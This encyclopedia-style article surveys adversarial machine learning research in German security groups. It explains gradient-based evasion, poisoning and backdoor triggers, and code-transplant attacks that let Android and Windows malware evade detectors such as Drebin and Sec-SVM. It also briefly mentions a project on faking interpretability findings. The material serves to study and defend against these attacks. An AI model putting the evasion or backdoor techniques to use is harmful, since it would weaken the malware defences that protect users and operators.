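# Adversarial machine learning in computer security research at Braunschweig, Berlin and Bochum

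## What does it mean to attack a machine-learning system?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people can deliberately make learning systems fail, and of how to build systems that withstand such attacks. In machine learning, a computer derives a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. A spam filter, for example, can learn its rule from a large collection of emails that people have already sorted into spam and ordinary mail, and few people could state that rule. The doctoral thesis *Security of machine learning systems*, from Bochum, attributes the security problem to learning from data, which allows many uses but also gives attackers openings that ordinary programs lack. NIST (2025), the American standards agency, uses the term "adversarial machine learning" only for attacks that exploit the "statistical, data-based nature" of learning systems, and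 treats a break-in at the server as a matter of ordinary computer security.

Security researchers at TU Braunschweig, TU Berlin and the Bochum institutes have worked on such attacks for more than a decade. Their targets include malware detectors, programs that identify who wrote a piece of code, speech recognition systems, and the software that prepares images for a model.

### From an object to a verdict

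Most of these systems are classifiers, which assign an object, such as an email or a photograph, to one of several classes. A classifier cannot compute with the object directly, so software first turns it into a list of numbers called the feature vector. For text, a simple scheme has one position for each word in a fixed vocabulary and records how often that word occurs. For a photograph, the numbers may just be the brightness values of the pixels. Software often has to prepare the object before this conversion, which is called preprocessing. For example, one widely used image network accepts only pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, so the software has to resize all other pictures to fit.

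The simplest classifiers multiply each number by a weight and add up the results. Suppose a spam filter gives the word "prize" a weight of 2, "invoice" a weight of 1 and "meeting" a weight of −3. An email that contains "prize" twice and "invoice" once scores 5. If the threshold is 4, the filter blocks it. If the sender adds the word "meeting" once, the score falls to 2 and the email goes through.

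Training adjusts the weights until the scores sort the examples as well as possible. A neural network stacks many such weighted sums in layers, with a nonlinear function after each. It also produces a score for every class at the end and predicts the class with the highest score.

### Why small changes suffice

Adding a word is a crude change, but image classifiers drew attention because changes too faint for a person to notice had the same effect. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation that needs only arithmetic. In a linear model with 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of plus or minus 1, an attacker can raise every input that has a positive weight by 0.01 and lower every input that has a negative weight by 0.01. Each change raises the score by 0.01, so together they raise it by 10. In general, with n inputs, weights of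 average size m and a change of ε to each input, the score moves by ε·m·n. The effect therefore grows with the number of inputs even though each input changes by only ε, and a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs.

An attack depends on the direction of its changes. Random noise of the same size does very little, because the effects of the individual changes mostly cancel out. If the attacker in the example tossed a coin for the sign of each change, the score would typically move by about 0.3. Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on noisy images did not protect networks either. These networks still got 86 to 90 percent of the attacked images wrong, about the same as a network without such training.

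For a linear model, the attacker can tell from the weights which way to change each input. For a neural network, the attacker uses the gradient, a list with one entry per input that gives the rate at which the score would change if that input went up a little. If the entry is positive, a small increase in the input raises the score, and if it is negative, a small increase lowers it. Backpropagation computes all the entries in a single backward pass through the network, so the attacker doesn't have to nudge each input in turn and record the result. Training also uses backpropagation, but it adjusts the weights and leaves the examples unchanged, whereas an attacker changes the example and leaves the weights alone.

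The method that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step of this kind:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

J is the error that training is meant to keep low, ∇ₓJ is its gradient with respect to the input x, and η is the change that the attacker adds. The attacker takes the sign of each entry in the gradient and moves the corresponding entry of x by ε in that direction. Stronger attacks take many small steps, recompute the gradient after each one, and trim any change that exceeds the permitted limit.

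One step is often enough to fool a model. On images of handwritten digits, the error rate of a linear model that told 3s from 7s rose from 1.6 to 99 percent. A neural network misclassified 89.4 percent of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent in its wrong answers. These attacks changed each pixel by a quarter of its range, which is plainly visible, but people can still read the digits easily. In a demonstration with a photograph, a step the size of the smallest difference an ordinary 8-bit image can store changed the network's answer.

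The arithmetic is exact for linear models. The attack also works on deep networks, but it is doubtful that the same arithmetic explains why. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a network's response bends more along the attack direction than along random ones, the opposite of what the linear account assumes.

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a trained model gives a wrong answer. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field by two of its early researchers, argues that the alteration need not be as small as possible. Demonstrations that use faint changes have spread the belief that it must be. A real attacker can alter the input up to some limit, and will go to that limit to make the wrong answer as reliable as possible. A spammer, for example, does not mind if an email looks different from last week's, provided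 it arrives and still sells the product. Biggio and Roli therefore want evaluators to plot accuracy against attack strength, since a classifier that is more accurate on clean data can fail sooner as attacks get stronger.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

A threat model states the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities, and calling a system "secure" means little without one. A simple threat model might describe a spammer who wants advertisements delivered, does not know the filter's weights, and can write anything that people can still read.

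Attacks differ first in what the attacker can change. An evasion attack changes an input at the time of use and leaves the trained model as it is, as when a spammer writes "pr1ze" for "prize". A poisoning attack changes the training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. NIST reports that around 2016 attackers sent millions of emails to try to mislead Gmail's spam classifier, which kept learning from incoming mail. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. To plant one, an attacker can add a small patch to some training images and change their labels, so that the network learns to associate the patch with the false label. A network for traffic signs might then recognise ordinary stop signs but classify those with a certain sticker as speed limits. Because the network works normally on other inputs, an ordinary test doesn't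 reveal the problem.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, as a company's own engineers do when they test their detector. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, like a malware author who uploads variants of a program to an online scanner and notes the verdicts. Researchers run white-box attacks, even though they can look unfair, because they come closest to the worst case and a defender rarely knows how much has leaked.

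Black-box attackers also know more than the name suggests. As Biggio and Roli observe, they know what task the model performs and can usually guess what kind of features it computes. They need this knowledge to choose changes that can affect the model's output. For example, adding code that never runs has no effect on a detector that only monitors a program's behavior as it runs. Attackers can also train a substitute model, attack it using gradients, and try the results on the real target. This often works because models that learn the same task tend to make similar mistakes.

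An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack around it. Surviving only attacks that predate a defence's publication is therefore weak evidence that the defence works. Biggio and Roli recount an example from 2013, when Šrndić and Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and then attacked it themselves. Their most aggressive strategy succeeded for 0.025 percent of the malicious files, which they credited to the detector's nonlinear way of computing scores. But their attack suited linear classifiers. Biggio and his colleagues designed one for nonlinear classifiers, following the gradient of the nonlinear score, and evaded detection. Šrndić and Laskov later used the same technique to show that PDF detectors like theirs were vulnerable. The pattern has recurred many times since. NIST cites a study by Tramèr and colleagues that defeated 13 published defences with attacks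 designed for them.

### Pixels and programs

All the attacks on images above depend on pixels being able to take any whole value from 0 to 255. An attacker who has computed a better list of numbers can therefore save it as a picture. When the target is a program, the computed numbers may not match any program that works. For example, the gradient may point towards three more opening brackets and no more closing ones, but no working program has those counts.

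Researchers distinguish the feature space, which contains the number vectors on which a model computes, from the problem space, which contains the real objects. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) formalizes the difference. For software, the mapping from object to vector usually has no inverse, so an attacker who finds a promising vector still does not know which program would produce it, or whether one exists. The mapping also has no gradient, so the attacker has to search among changes to the program itself and keep those that move the model's score in the desired direction.

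Pierazzi and colleagues list four conditions that anyone who designs such an attack should spell out. The first is which changes the attacker can make automatically; in many cases adding code is safe and deleting it is not. Second, the altered object must keep its function. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave alike, so researchers run both through a set of tests and compare the results. Third, the object must look plausible to a person who inspects it. Fourth, it must survive preprocessing, such as the removal of code that never runs.

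Even a permitted change can fail, because whatever the attacker inserts brings other features with it, and some of these may push the score back. Erwin Quiring and colleagues at Braunschweig called the difficulty of moving between a program and its features, in either direction, the problem-feature space dilemma. The size of the change, which is central for images, matters much less here. An attacker may add a thousand lines to a program as long as it still runs and nobody becomes suspicious.

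### When the model is a security tool

People who write malware want it to get past detectors, whereas a classifier that sorts holiday photographs may never face an opponent. Domingos (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, pointed out that nearly all methods for learning from data assume that the source of the data does not react to the analyst. In spam and fraud detection it does react, and a classifier's performance can decline quickly after release as opponents learn to defeat it. The only remedy at the time was to rebuild the classifier by hand repeatedly.

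The opponent is only part of the difficulty. In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why machine learning had done so much worse at detecting intrusions in computer networks than at other tasks. They argued that finding attacks is a fundamentally different problem, partly because errors have serious consequences. Attacks are rare among many harmless events, and a person has to investigate each alarm.

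Suppose a detector examines 10,100 files, 100 of which are malicious. It flags 99 of the malicious files and, by mistake, 100 of the harmless ones.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate, also called recall | Share of malicious files that the detector flags | 99 of 100, or 99% |
| False-positive rate | Share of harmless files that the detector wrongly flags | 100 of 10,000, or 1% |
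| Precision | Share of flagged files that are malicious | 99 of 199, or about 50% |

Half of all alarms are false, even though the first two figures look excellent. Overlooking this is known as the base-rate fallacy. Analysts who chase one false alarm for every real one will eventually stop trusting the detector. Plain accuracy, the share of all files that a detector classifies correctly, is misleading because a detector that never flags anything would classify 99 percent of these files correctly.

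An operator can raise the threshold to get fewer false alarms, but then more malicious files score below it, and an attacker no longer has to push the score down as far. According to NIST, systems that look for unusual behaviour need very low rates of both false alarms and missed attacks, and trying to achieve both at once leaves them more open to manipulation.

### How the field arose

NIST dates the earliest related theory to 1988, but the practical work began in 2004, when Dalvi, Domingos and others treated spam filtering as a game between classifier and opponent. They assumed that the attacker knew the filter perfectly. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called that assumption unrealistic and studied attackers who must first find out how a filter works and who incur a penalty for every feature they change. According to Biggio and Roli, spammers began moving their text into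 attached images in 2005. When filters learned to extract the text, spammers covered the images with noise much like that in the puzzles websites use to keep out spam bots. Poisoning attacks followed in 2006 on systems that generate signatures for computer worms, and in 2008 on spam filters. In 2013 and 2014, Szegedy and colleagues showed that barely visible changes fool deep image networks. They discovered this while studying what such networks learn, and had expected that an object would have to change visibly before the network changed its answer.

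That discovery expanded the field and shifted it towards images. NIST counted more than 11,000 preprints between 2021 and July 2024. Pierazzi and colleagues found that only about 40 of the roughly 1,600 papers from the six years before their own were on malware, and many of those worked only in the feature space. Konrad Rieck's group in Berlin studies both images and malware. The 2026 entries in Machine Learning and Security's *Publications* include papers on image filters that produce adversarial examples, printed patterns that take control of autonomous vehicles, and malicious code that language models repeatedly rewrite.

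## Who does this research, and how is it organised?

Most of this research comes from two groups. Konrad Rieck leads a team that began in Göttingen, moved to Braunschweig and now works in Berlin. A much larger community works in Bochum, in western Germany, where three institutions share many professors. The two groups overlap because Rieck is also a principal investigator (a senior researcher responsible for part of a funded programme) in CASA, a security research programme based in Bochum.

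### From Göttingen to Berlin

Rieck earned a doctorate at TU Berlin and worked at Fraunhofer FIRST, a Berlin research institute, before moving to the University of Göttingen. In his Göttingen years, machine learning was mostly a tool for defenders. The earliest Göttingen project listed in TU Berlin's *Research Projects* began in 2011 and used machine learning to detect and analyse threats to communication services. Later projects looked for intrusions in industrial networks, with the energy company Vattenfall, and for security flaws in source code.

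The group moved to TU Braunschweig around 2016. Erwin Quiring, who later worked there on image-scaling attacks, started as a research assistant in Göttingen as late as November 2015, according to the University of Innsbruck's *Dr. Erwin Quiring*, and six of the seven Braunschweig projects began in 2016 or later. The first project on attacks against learning itself, TWINS, began in 2018. It compared these attacks with attacks on digital watermarks, hidden marks that can identify an image's owner, because the two fields had developed separately but repeatedly encountered similar attacks. ELSA, a project on explaining the decisions of neural networks in security, followed in 2019. It was part of CASA, so the group's formal tie to Bochum dates from its Braunschweig years.

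Rieck started at TU Berlin on January 1, 2023, according to *Prof. Dr. Konrad Rieck*, from the Berlin Institute for the Foundations of Learning and Data (BIFOLD). His chair, Machine Learning and Security, belongs to BIFOLD, which is part of the university. Rieck writes in *Prof. Dr. Konrad Rieck* that he is also the institute's deputy director. TU Berlin's *Research Team*, which predates the latest departures, lists two postdoctoral researchers and eight doctoral students in his group.

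Several former members have taken positions elsewhere. Christian Wressnegger is a professor at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT). Alexander Warnecke, who defended a thesis on explainable machine learning in April 2024, joined the software company Databricks. Quiring moved to Ruhr University Bochum, where he is listed under the CASA programme's work on secure systems on its page *Erwin Quiring*.

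Daniel Arp has moved around the most. He took his doctorate in Braunschweig and, according to TU Berlin's *Dr. Daniel Arp*, was a visiting researcher at two London universities from September 2022 to July 2023. He rejoined Rieck's group in November 2023. Arp is now an assistant professor at TU Wien in Vienna, and TU Wien's *Daniel Christopher Arp* lists a project on robust and explainable AI defences that runs until 2030, funded by the Vienna Science and Technology Fund.

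### Three institutions in Bochum

Ruhr University Bochum's *CASA* (2026) traces the city's role in IT security to a businessman's idea around the turn of the millennium. The Horst Görtz Institute for IT Security (HGI), named after the entrepreneur Horst Görtz, dates from the early 2000s and is part of the university's Faculty of Computer Science. CASA counts 16 security start-ups from HGI, more than from any other institution in Germany.

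The Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy (MPI-SP), founded in 2019, is independent of the university. It belongs to the Max Planck Society, a publicly funded association that runs research institutes across Germany. Its founding directors are Gilles Barthe, who works on proving programs correct, and Christof Paar, who works on the security of hardware and embedded devices and also holds a post at the university. Thorsten Holz and the cryptographer Peter Schwabe are also directors.

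The HGI hosts CASA, a temporary research programme that funds joint work by researchers at Ruhr University Bochum, the Max Planck institute and several universities elsewhere. The cryptographer Eike Kiltz is its speaker, or head, and leads it with Paar, Ghassan Karame and Angela Sasse. CASA lists 41 principal investigators, of whom 22 have a post at the university and 15 at the Max Planck institute. Paar is in both groups, and Rieck is the only investigator from Berlin.

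### What a cluster of excellence is

CASA is a "cluster of excellence", a large research grant that German universities compete for. The federal and state governments provide the money, and the German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's main public funder of university research, runs the competition. The grants support projects in internationally competitive fields, and the DFG calls for proposals every seven years (Kremer, 2025, *CASA Cluster of Excellence Receives Funding for Another Seven Years*).

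In May 2025 the funders chose 70 clusters from 98 full proposals. According to a notice on idw, a German science news service, the clusters will share €539 million a year from January 2026, an average of €7.7 million each. CASA's funding is close to that average, at about €53 million over seven years, or €7.6 million a year, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Ceremonial launch of the new funding phase*. Renewal is common but not automatic. TU Dortmund University's *Major Success in the Excellence Strategy* reports that 45 of the 70 winners were existing clusters.

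CASA's first term began on January 1, 2019, and the new one ends on December 31, 2032. CASA originally stood for "Cyber Security in the Age of Large-Scale Adversaries", meaning opponents with the resources of a state, but between the two terms the cluster was renamed "CASA – Securing the Digital Society". HGI's *Excellence Strategy* names the partners as the Max Planck institute, TU Berlin, the University of Bonn and the University of Duisburg-Essen. It also lists three priorities for the new term: the security of quantum technologies, protection against AI-based disinformation and social polarization, and new defences against ransomware, which is malware that locks a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment.

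### Where machine learning fits in

In its first term CASA had four research areas, which it calls hubs: future cryptography, embedded security, secure systems, and usability. Machine learning came under secure systems, in a subsection that CASA's *Research and Transfer* calls "Intelligent Security Systems". There are now six hubs. The HGI's outline of them covers quantum-resistant cryptography, the security of new technologies, trustworthy software, decentralised applications, and the human and social side of security. It doesn't mention machine learning by name, but CASA is funding a new project by Rieck's group on the security of language models.

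Eight of the 41 principal investigators name machine learning or AI as a main focus, and 12 name cryptography. Most of the others work on software, hardware, networks, privacy, or how people use security technology. These figures come from the investigators' own descriptions of their work and give a rough idea of the proportions.

Only some of these eight people study attacks on learning systems. Karame lists machine learning security as a research interest, Rieck and Holz work at the intersection of security and machine learning, and Bilal Zafar lists robustness among several interests. The other four are Asja Fischer, who develops deep learning methods; Nils Jansen, who studies safe decision-making by AI; Veelasha Moonsamy, who applies machine learning to security; and Meeyoung Cha, whose interests include language models and the accuracy of online information.

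The work of Marcel Böhme's group at the Max Planck institute is typical of the majority. The group studies how to find security flaws in software automatically, mainly through fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for failures. One of its methods is the default setting in LibFuzzer, a tool behind the largest fuzzing platforms at Google and Microsoft. The institute credits the group's tools with finding more than 100 bugs in widely used software, over 70 of them security vulnerabilities listed in the American national database.

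Rieck's group works much closer to the subject, but also on other topics. CASA's *Konrad Rieck* page lists 22 papers from the first term. Judging by their titles, about a third cover unrelated security topics, such as websites that secretly mine cryptocurrency in a visitor's browser, or a way to communicate with computers that have no network connection. In 2024 a leading security conference gave Rieck, his former doctoral student Fabian Yamaguchi and their co-authors an award for the lasting influence of their paper on code property graphs, which represent programs so that analysts can search them for flaws.

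### The Ruhr Innovation Lab

CASA also helped Ruhr University Bochum qualify to apply for long-term funding for the whole institution, which is open to universities with enough clusters of excellence, either alone or as a consortium. Bochum and TU Dortmund University applied together as the Ruhr Innovation Lab, based on CASA and two clusters in other fields, RESOLV and Color Meets Flavor. In May 2026 an international panel spent three days on campus reviewing the proposal, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Ruhr Innovation Lab Reviewed* (2026).

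The Ruhr Innovation Lab, a joint bid by RUB and TU Dortmund, succeeded on October 2, 2026. The official announcement, Wissenschaftsrat's *Entscheidungen über neue Exzellenzstandorte getroffen* (2026), lists it as one of five new sites chosen from eleven applicants. Ten existing sites had already secured an extension in March, so there will be 15 from January 2027. Prost (2026), in *RUB und TU Dortmund feiern Erfolg in der Exzellenzstrategie*, counts twelve single universities and three consortia among them. The award is for the two universities' joint strategy, which covers research, teaching and ties with business. Making digital systems more trustworthy is the stated aim closest to security research.

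### People who move between the sites

Thorsten Holz worked at Ruhr University Bochum from 2010 to 2021 and was co-spokesperson of CASA for the last two of those years, according to the Max Planck Society's *Prof. Dr. Thorsten Holz*. He then moved to CISPA, a national research centre for information security in Saarbrücken. He has since returned to Bochum as a director of the Max Planck institute, and is again one of CASA's principal investigators. Lea Schönherr, who studied attacks on speech recognition in Bochum, also moved to CISPA.

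Thorsten Eisenhofer has worked at all three sites. He wrote his thesis, *Security of machine learning systems*, at Ruhr University Bochum; dblp, a database of computer science publications, dates it to 2023. In August of that year he presented a paper, written with Holz, Quiring, Rieck and others, on manipulating the software that assigns submitted papers to reviewers. He joined Rieck's group three weeks later, and by March 2026 he too was at CISPA, where he has a tenure-track position. In *Our New Faculty Dr. Thorsten Eisenhofer Introduces Himself*, Theobald (2026) describes him as a researcher who came to machine learning from the security of ordinary software and still thinks about whole systems first.

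Researchers tend to keep working together after these moves. In 2024, when Eisenhofer was in Berlin, he and Schönherr published papers on keeping information confidential in systems built on language models. They also worked with Holz and Fischer on a study of how well people recognise artificially generated media. In the same year, Paar wrote a paper with Warnecke and Rieck on hiding backdoors in the hardware that runs a model. The paper combined Paar's expertise in chips with the Berlin group's expertise in machine learning.

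### Who pays for the projects

Professors in Germany pay for much of their research with grants that last three to five years. The main funders of Rieck's recent projects are the DFG, the federal research ministry and the European Research Council (ERC), which makes large awards to individual researchers.

| Project | Funder | Years | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| MALFOY | ERC | 2023 to 2027 or 2028 | Find out how attackers could use machine learning, and develop defences |
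| AIGENCY | Federal research ministry | 2023–2026 | Study generative AI as a new tool and a new threat in computer security |
| ALISON | DFG | 2023–2026 | Study attacks and defences in the problem space |
| TELLY | DFG, through CASA | 2023–2026 | Test the limits of machine learning in finding software vulnerabilities |
| DISTEL | DFG, through CASA | 2026–2029 | Compare how language models behave across model variants, software and hardware |
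| CYBERAIT | Federal research ministry | 2026–2028 | Build the framework for a national contest in finding vulnerabilities with AI |
| AMIRA | BIFOLD | 2027–2030 | Study how attackers can produce false explanations of a model's inner workings |

Only some of these projects are about attacking models. In MALFOY, machine learning is the attacker's tool, and the target can be any computer system. The project investigates whether learning algorithms can find security flaws, write the code that exploits them, and put together whole attacks. When the grant began, little research had been done on how a hacker would use machine learning, according to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects. TU Berlin gives the project's end date as 2027 on the group's home page and 2028 in the list of projects.

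TELLY and CYBERAIT also treat machine learning as a tool. The group runs CYBERAIT jointly with the Max Planck institute in Bochum. Teams will compete over two years with their own AI systems, and the organisers will evaluate all entries under the same conditions. AIGENCY covers both sides. Its partners are CISPA, the Fraunhofer institute AISEC, Freie Universität Berlin and the German AI company Aleph Alpha.

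ALISON, DISTEL and AMIRA deal with weaknesses in the models themselves. The same language model can behave differently on different software or hardware, and DISTEL examines whether these differences affect security. AMIRA is about mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out which internal computations produce a model's answers. According to TU Berlin, it will investigate how someone could alter a model or its inputs so that this analysis finds mechanisms that don't exist, and how to detect such deception. AMIRA's partners are Imperial College London and KIT, where Wressnegger works. The group was advertising a doctoral position for the project in November 2026.

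### Running a conference

Rieck was a program chair of the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) in 2025 and 2026. Program chairs organise the review of submitted papers and oversee which are accepted. This gives them influence over what the field reads, because computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences. SaTML held its fourth meeting in March 2026 and covers privacy, fairness and interpretability as well as attacks and defences.

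The 2025 meeting was in Copenhagen, and TU Berlin lists Rieck and Somesh Jha as editors of its proceedings. The 2026 meeting was in Munich, where Rieck shared the role with Rachel Cummings of Columbia University, according to BIFOLD's *SaTML 2026 Conference Contributions* (2026). Eisenhofer and Stefan Czybik, a doctoral student in Berlin, were the web chairs, and Eisenhofer also sat on the committee that reviewed submissions. The Munich programme included a paper by Arp, Lorenz Linhardt of BIFOLD and colleagues in London on building reliable datasets for testing Android malware detectors.

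## How are malware detectors evaded?

Drebin, a malware detector for Android phones, is a common test case for evasion attacks. Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014) presented it in *DREBIN*, when Rieck's group was still in Göttingen.

### How Drebin reaches a verdict

Android at the time asked users to approve a list of permissions whenever they installed an app, and many users approved everything. Monitoring apps as they ran caught malware well but took too much computing power for a phone. Drebin instead uses static analysis, which examines an app without running it. It collects eight sets of text strings from the app's compiled code and its manifest, where the developer declares what the app needs. Several of these sets concern API calls, which an app makes to use functions that Android provides.

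| Source | Feature set | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest | Hardware components | Parts of the phone that the app asks for, such as GPS or the camera |
| Manifest | Requested permissions | For example, permission to send text messages |
| Manifest | App components | Names of screens and background services, which variants of a malware family often share |
| Manifest | Filtered intents | System messages that the app listens for, such as the one sent when the phone has started |
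| Code | Restricted API calls | Calls that require a permission, whether or not the app requested it |
| Code | Used permissions | Permissions that the app both requests and uses |
| Code | Suspicious API calls | Calls common in malware, such as reading the device's identity number |
| Code | Network addresses | IP addresses, host names and web addresses |

The apps in the original study contained about 545,000 different strings. Drebin turns each app into a vector with one position per string, which is 1 if the app contains the string and 0 if it doesn't. A linear support vector machine then learns a weight for every string. This method looks for a flat boundary between harmless and malicious examples that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. After training, a verdict takes only addition:

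f(x) = Σ wₛ, over all strings s that the app x contains

Drebin flags the app if the total is above a threshold. Training happens on a separate computer, and the phone downloads a finished model of about 280 kilobytes. Checking an app took about ten seconds on the devices of the time.

Drebin uses the same sum to explain its result. It inserts the app's strings with the largest weights into prepared sentences, such as "App uses hardware feature camera", and shows these to the user with a score. Members of the FakeInstaller family, for example, send text messages to expensive numbers that belong to the malware's authors. Their two top strings were a function for sending text messages, with a weight of 1.12, and the permission to send them, with 0.84. Most of the harmless apps that Drebin flagged also used text messaging, so the user still has to judge whether an app has a good reason to do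 so.

Arp and colleagues collected 131,611 apps between August 2010 and October 2012, nearly three quarters of them from Google's store and the rest from Chinese and Russian markets, malware forums and other websites. They labelled an app malicious if at least two of ten antivirus scanners flagged it. After removing adware, they had 123,453 harmless and 5,560 malicious apps. They trained Drebin on a random two thirds of these and tested it on the rest, and did this ten times. On average it detected 94 percent of the malware at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, while three earlier methods detected between 10 and 50 percent at that rate. Drebin also detected more malware than nine of the ten scanners did, although the scanners had lower false-positive rates, at most 0.3 percent.

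Whether a false-alarm rate of 1 percent is low enough depends on where the detector runs. The average American smartphone had 41 apps in 2012, so most users would see at most one false alarm. But the paper also proposes using Drebin to scan whole app stores, where 100,000 harmless apps would produce about 1,000 false alarms.

A further experiment removed one malware family at a time from the training data. Drebin then detected that family poorly, but adding ten samples of it raised average detection by more than 25 percent. A few examples help this much because many members of a family are the same app with small changes.

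### Why researchers keep attacking it

Arp and colleagues gave other researchers their malware samples and all the extracted features. They also described the method in enough detail for Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) to rebuild it and reproduce the results in *TESSERACT*, which is possible with few commercial detectors.

The other attraction is that the detector is linear. An attacker who knows the weights can sort them and make the most effective changes first, and it is clear why an attack worked. The original paper warned that attackers could lower the score by adding harmless features.

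Suppose an app contains two malicious features with weights of 1.2 and 0.8, and the detector flags any app that scores 0 or more. The attacker can add harmless features with weights of −1.1 and −1.0. Now suppose training had limited every weight to between −0.5 and 0.5, and the attacker has a third harmless feature to add.

| Harmless features added | Score without a limit | Score with the limit |
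|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| One | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Two | −0.1 (hidden) | 0.0 (still flagged) |
| Three | not needed | −0.5 (hidden) |

With the limit, the attacker needs only one extra addition here, because the limit also halves the malicious app's score. The limit can help a real detector more, because training has to spread the weight over many more features and the attacker then has to offset more of them.

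### A classifier with evenly spread weights

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, built such a classifier. Most of them worked in Cagliari, in Italy, and Arp and Rieck were among the co-authors. Their Sec-SVM trains in the same way as Drebin but keeps every weight between a lower and an upper bound. The reasoning fits in one line. If an attacker changes K features of an app x to get x′, then

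f(x) − f(x′) ≤ K · max |w|

where max |w| is the size of the largest weight. Ten changes can therefore lower the score by at most 5 if the limit is 0.5. In the experiments the largest weight averaged about 2.5 for Drebin and 0.5 for Sec-SVM. Demontis and colleagues chose the bounds by simulating attacks during training and balancing robustness against ordinary detection.

They tested five scenarios, in order of how much the attacker knows:

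- In the zero-effort scenario, the attacker changes nothing.
- In the obfuscation scenario, the attacker knows nothing about the detector and runs the malware through DexGuard, a commercial tool that makes honest apps harder to copy.
- In a mimicry attack, the attacker knows the features, has a separate collection of apps, and makes malware resemble the harmless ones.
- With limited knowledge, the attacker also knows the learning algorithm and trains a substitute model.
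- With perfect knowledge, the attacker has the weights themselves.

The data were close to Drebin's original collection, with a second set of about 1,500 malicious apps for the obfuscation tests. Obfuscation with DexGuard, which changes the code but leaves the manifest mostly intact, had little effect, and detection never fell below 90 percent at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. Attacks aimed at the model reduced detection far more. An attacker with perfect knowledge had to change only two features to bring Drebin's detection rate down to 60 percent, compared with fifteen for Sec-SVM. The paper describes this as a roughly tenfold improvement, though those two figures give a factor of 7.5.

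Mimicry attacks needed more changes than attacks with better knowledge of the detector, but after enough changes, the feature vectors of malicious apps were almost the same as those of harmless ones. No weights can separate two groups with the same features, so at that point the problem is the choice of features.

Demontis and colleagues changed the feature vectors but did not build the corresponding apps. Their case for Sec-SVM assumes that fifteen changes are much harder to make than two, because each change to a real app risks breaking it. If an attacker can add many harmless features without breaking the app, Sec-SVM loses most of its advantage.

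### Building the app as well as the vector

Pierazzi and colleagues tested this assumption by producing working apps. Besides the four requirements for such attacks (available transformations, preserved semantics, plausibility and robustness to preprocessing), their framework gives a name, side-effect features, to whatever else changes when an attacker makes a planned change. The finished app has the vector

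x + δ + η

where x describes the original app, δ is the change the attacker wanted, and η contains the side effects. For example, a new API call may need valid parameters and supporting code, which bring in strings of their own. The attacker usually can't calculate their effect on the score in advance.

The framework also implies that an attack on a real object can exist only if some permitted change to its feature vector would fool the model. Success is guaranteed if the attacker can also produce every permitted change exactly. This second condition roughly holds for attacks on images, but not for malware.

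The attack on Drebin transplants working pieces of code from harmless apps into malware, together with everything those pieces need. Each piece contains features with strongly negative weights. To estimate side effects, the attacker first inserts each piece into a nearly empty app and discards it if it raises the score overall. A greedy search then adds the most useful pieces until the malware's score falls below the threshold.

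The attack is designed around the four requirements. It only adds code that never runs, so the malicious behaviour stays the same. The added code sits behind a condition that static analysis cannot easily resolve, which keeps tools that delete unused code from removing it. For plausibility, the attack uses real code, and each piece may add at most one new permission and none that Android classes as dangerous.

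Pierazzi and colleagues used 152,632 harmless and 17,625 malicious apps from 2017 and 2018, and assumed that the attacker knew the model perfectly. They attacked only malware that the classifier had detected. Every modified app evaded both Drebin and Sec-SVM. This 100 percent success rate excludes apps on which the program-analysis software crashed, so it isn't the share of all malware that the tool could disguise. Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds and never more than about 33 minutes. The modified apps installed and started on an emulator, but the researchers didn't test every function.

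Sec-SVM forced the attack to add more features, but this took little extra effort once the attacker could transplant code automatically. The apps that evaded Sec-SVM differed only slightly in their general statistics from those that evaded Drebin, and most stayed within the range of ordinary apps. Counting changed features had therefore made Sec-SVM seem more secure than it was. Sec-SVM also detected only 4,108 of the 5,952 unaltered malicious test apps, while Drebin detected 5,330. The gap was much smaller in the Cagliari experiments, which compared the classifiers at the same false-positive rate.

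### Several defences at once

The transplant attack works because harmless features lower the score. A monotonic classifier prevents this, since adding a feature can only raise its score or leave it unchanged. However, it is less accurate. Pierazzi and colleagues cite a study of Windows malware in which such a classifier lost 13 percent of its detection rate on average and raised many false alarms. An attacker might also do the reverse and insert a small piece of malicious code into a harmless app.

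A monotonic model may be too weak to use alone but still useful alongside other models. *Against All Odds* (Quiring, Pirch and colleagues, 2020) describes PEberus, a system in which the Braunschweig group combined a monotonic model with others. It won the defence track of a 2020 Microsoft competition on Windows malware. Each defence had to detect at least 90 percent of ordinary malware, flag no more than 1 percent of harmless files, and return a result within five seconds. Attackers then received 50 malicious programs to disguise. They saw only each defence's yes-or-no result, and the organisers ran the altered programs to check that they behaved as before.

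Windows program files contain areas that have no effect when the program runs, such as padding between sections or extra data at the end, but a classifier may still read them. Attackers can fill these areas with text from harmless programs without changing the working code. Quiring and colleagues use the term "semantic gap" for this mismatch between what the classifier reads and what the program runs.

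PEberus flags a file if any one of its components does:

- Three simple checks look for filled padding, an unusually large block of data at the end, and repeated sections.
- Four models use Ember, a public set of features from more than a million Windows files. All four leave out the file header, where an attacker can easily alter details such as the date, and two use a smaller set of features that is harder to manipulate.
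- A monotonic model counts patterns of bytes, and hand-written signatures cover well-known malware.
- A memory of flagged files lets the system recognise a slightly altered copy when an attacker tries again.

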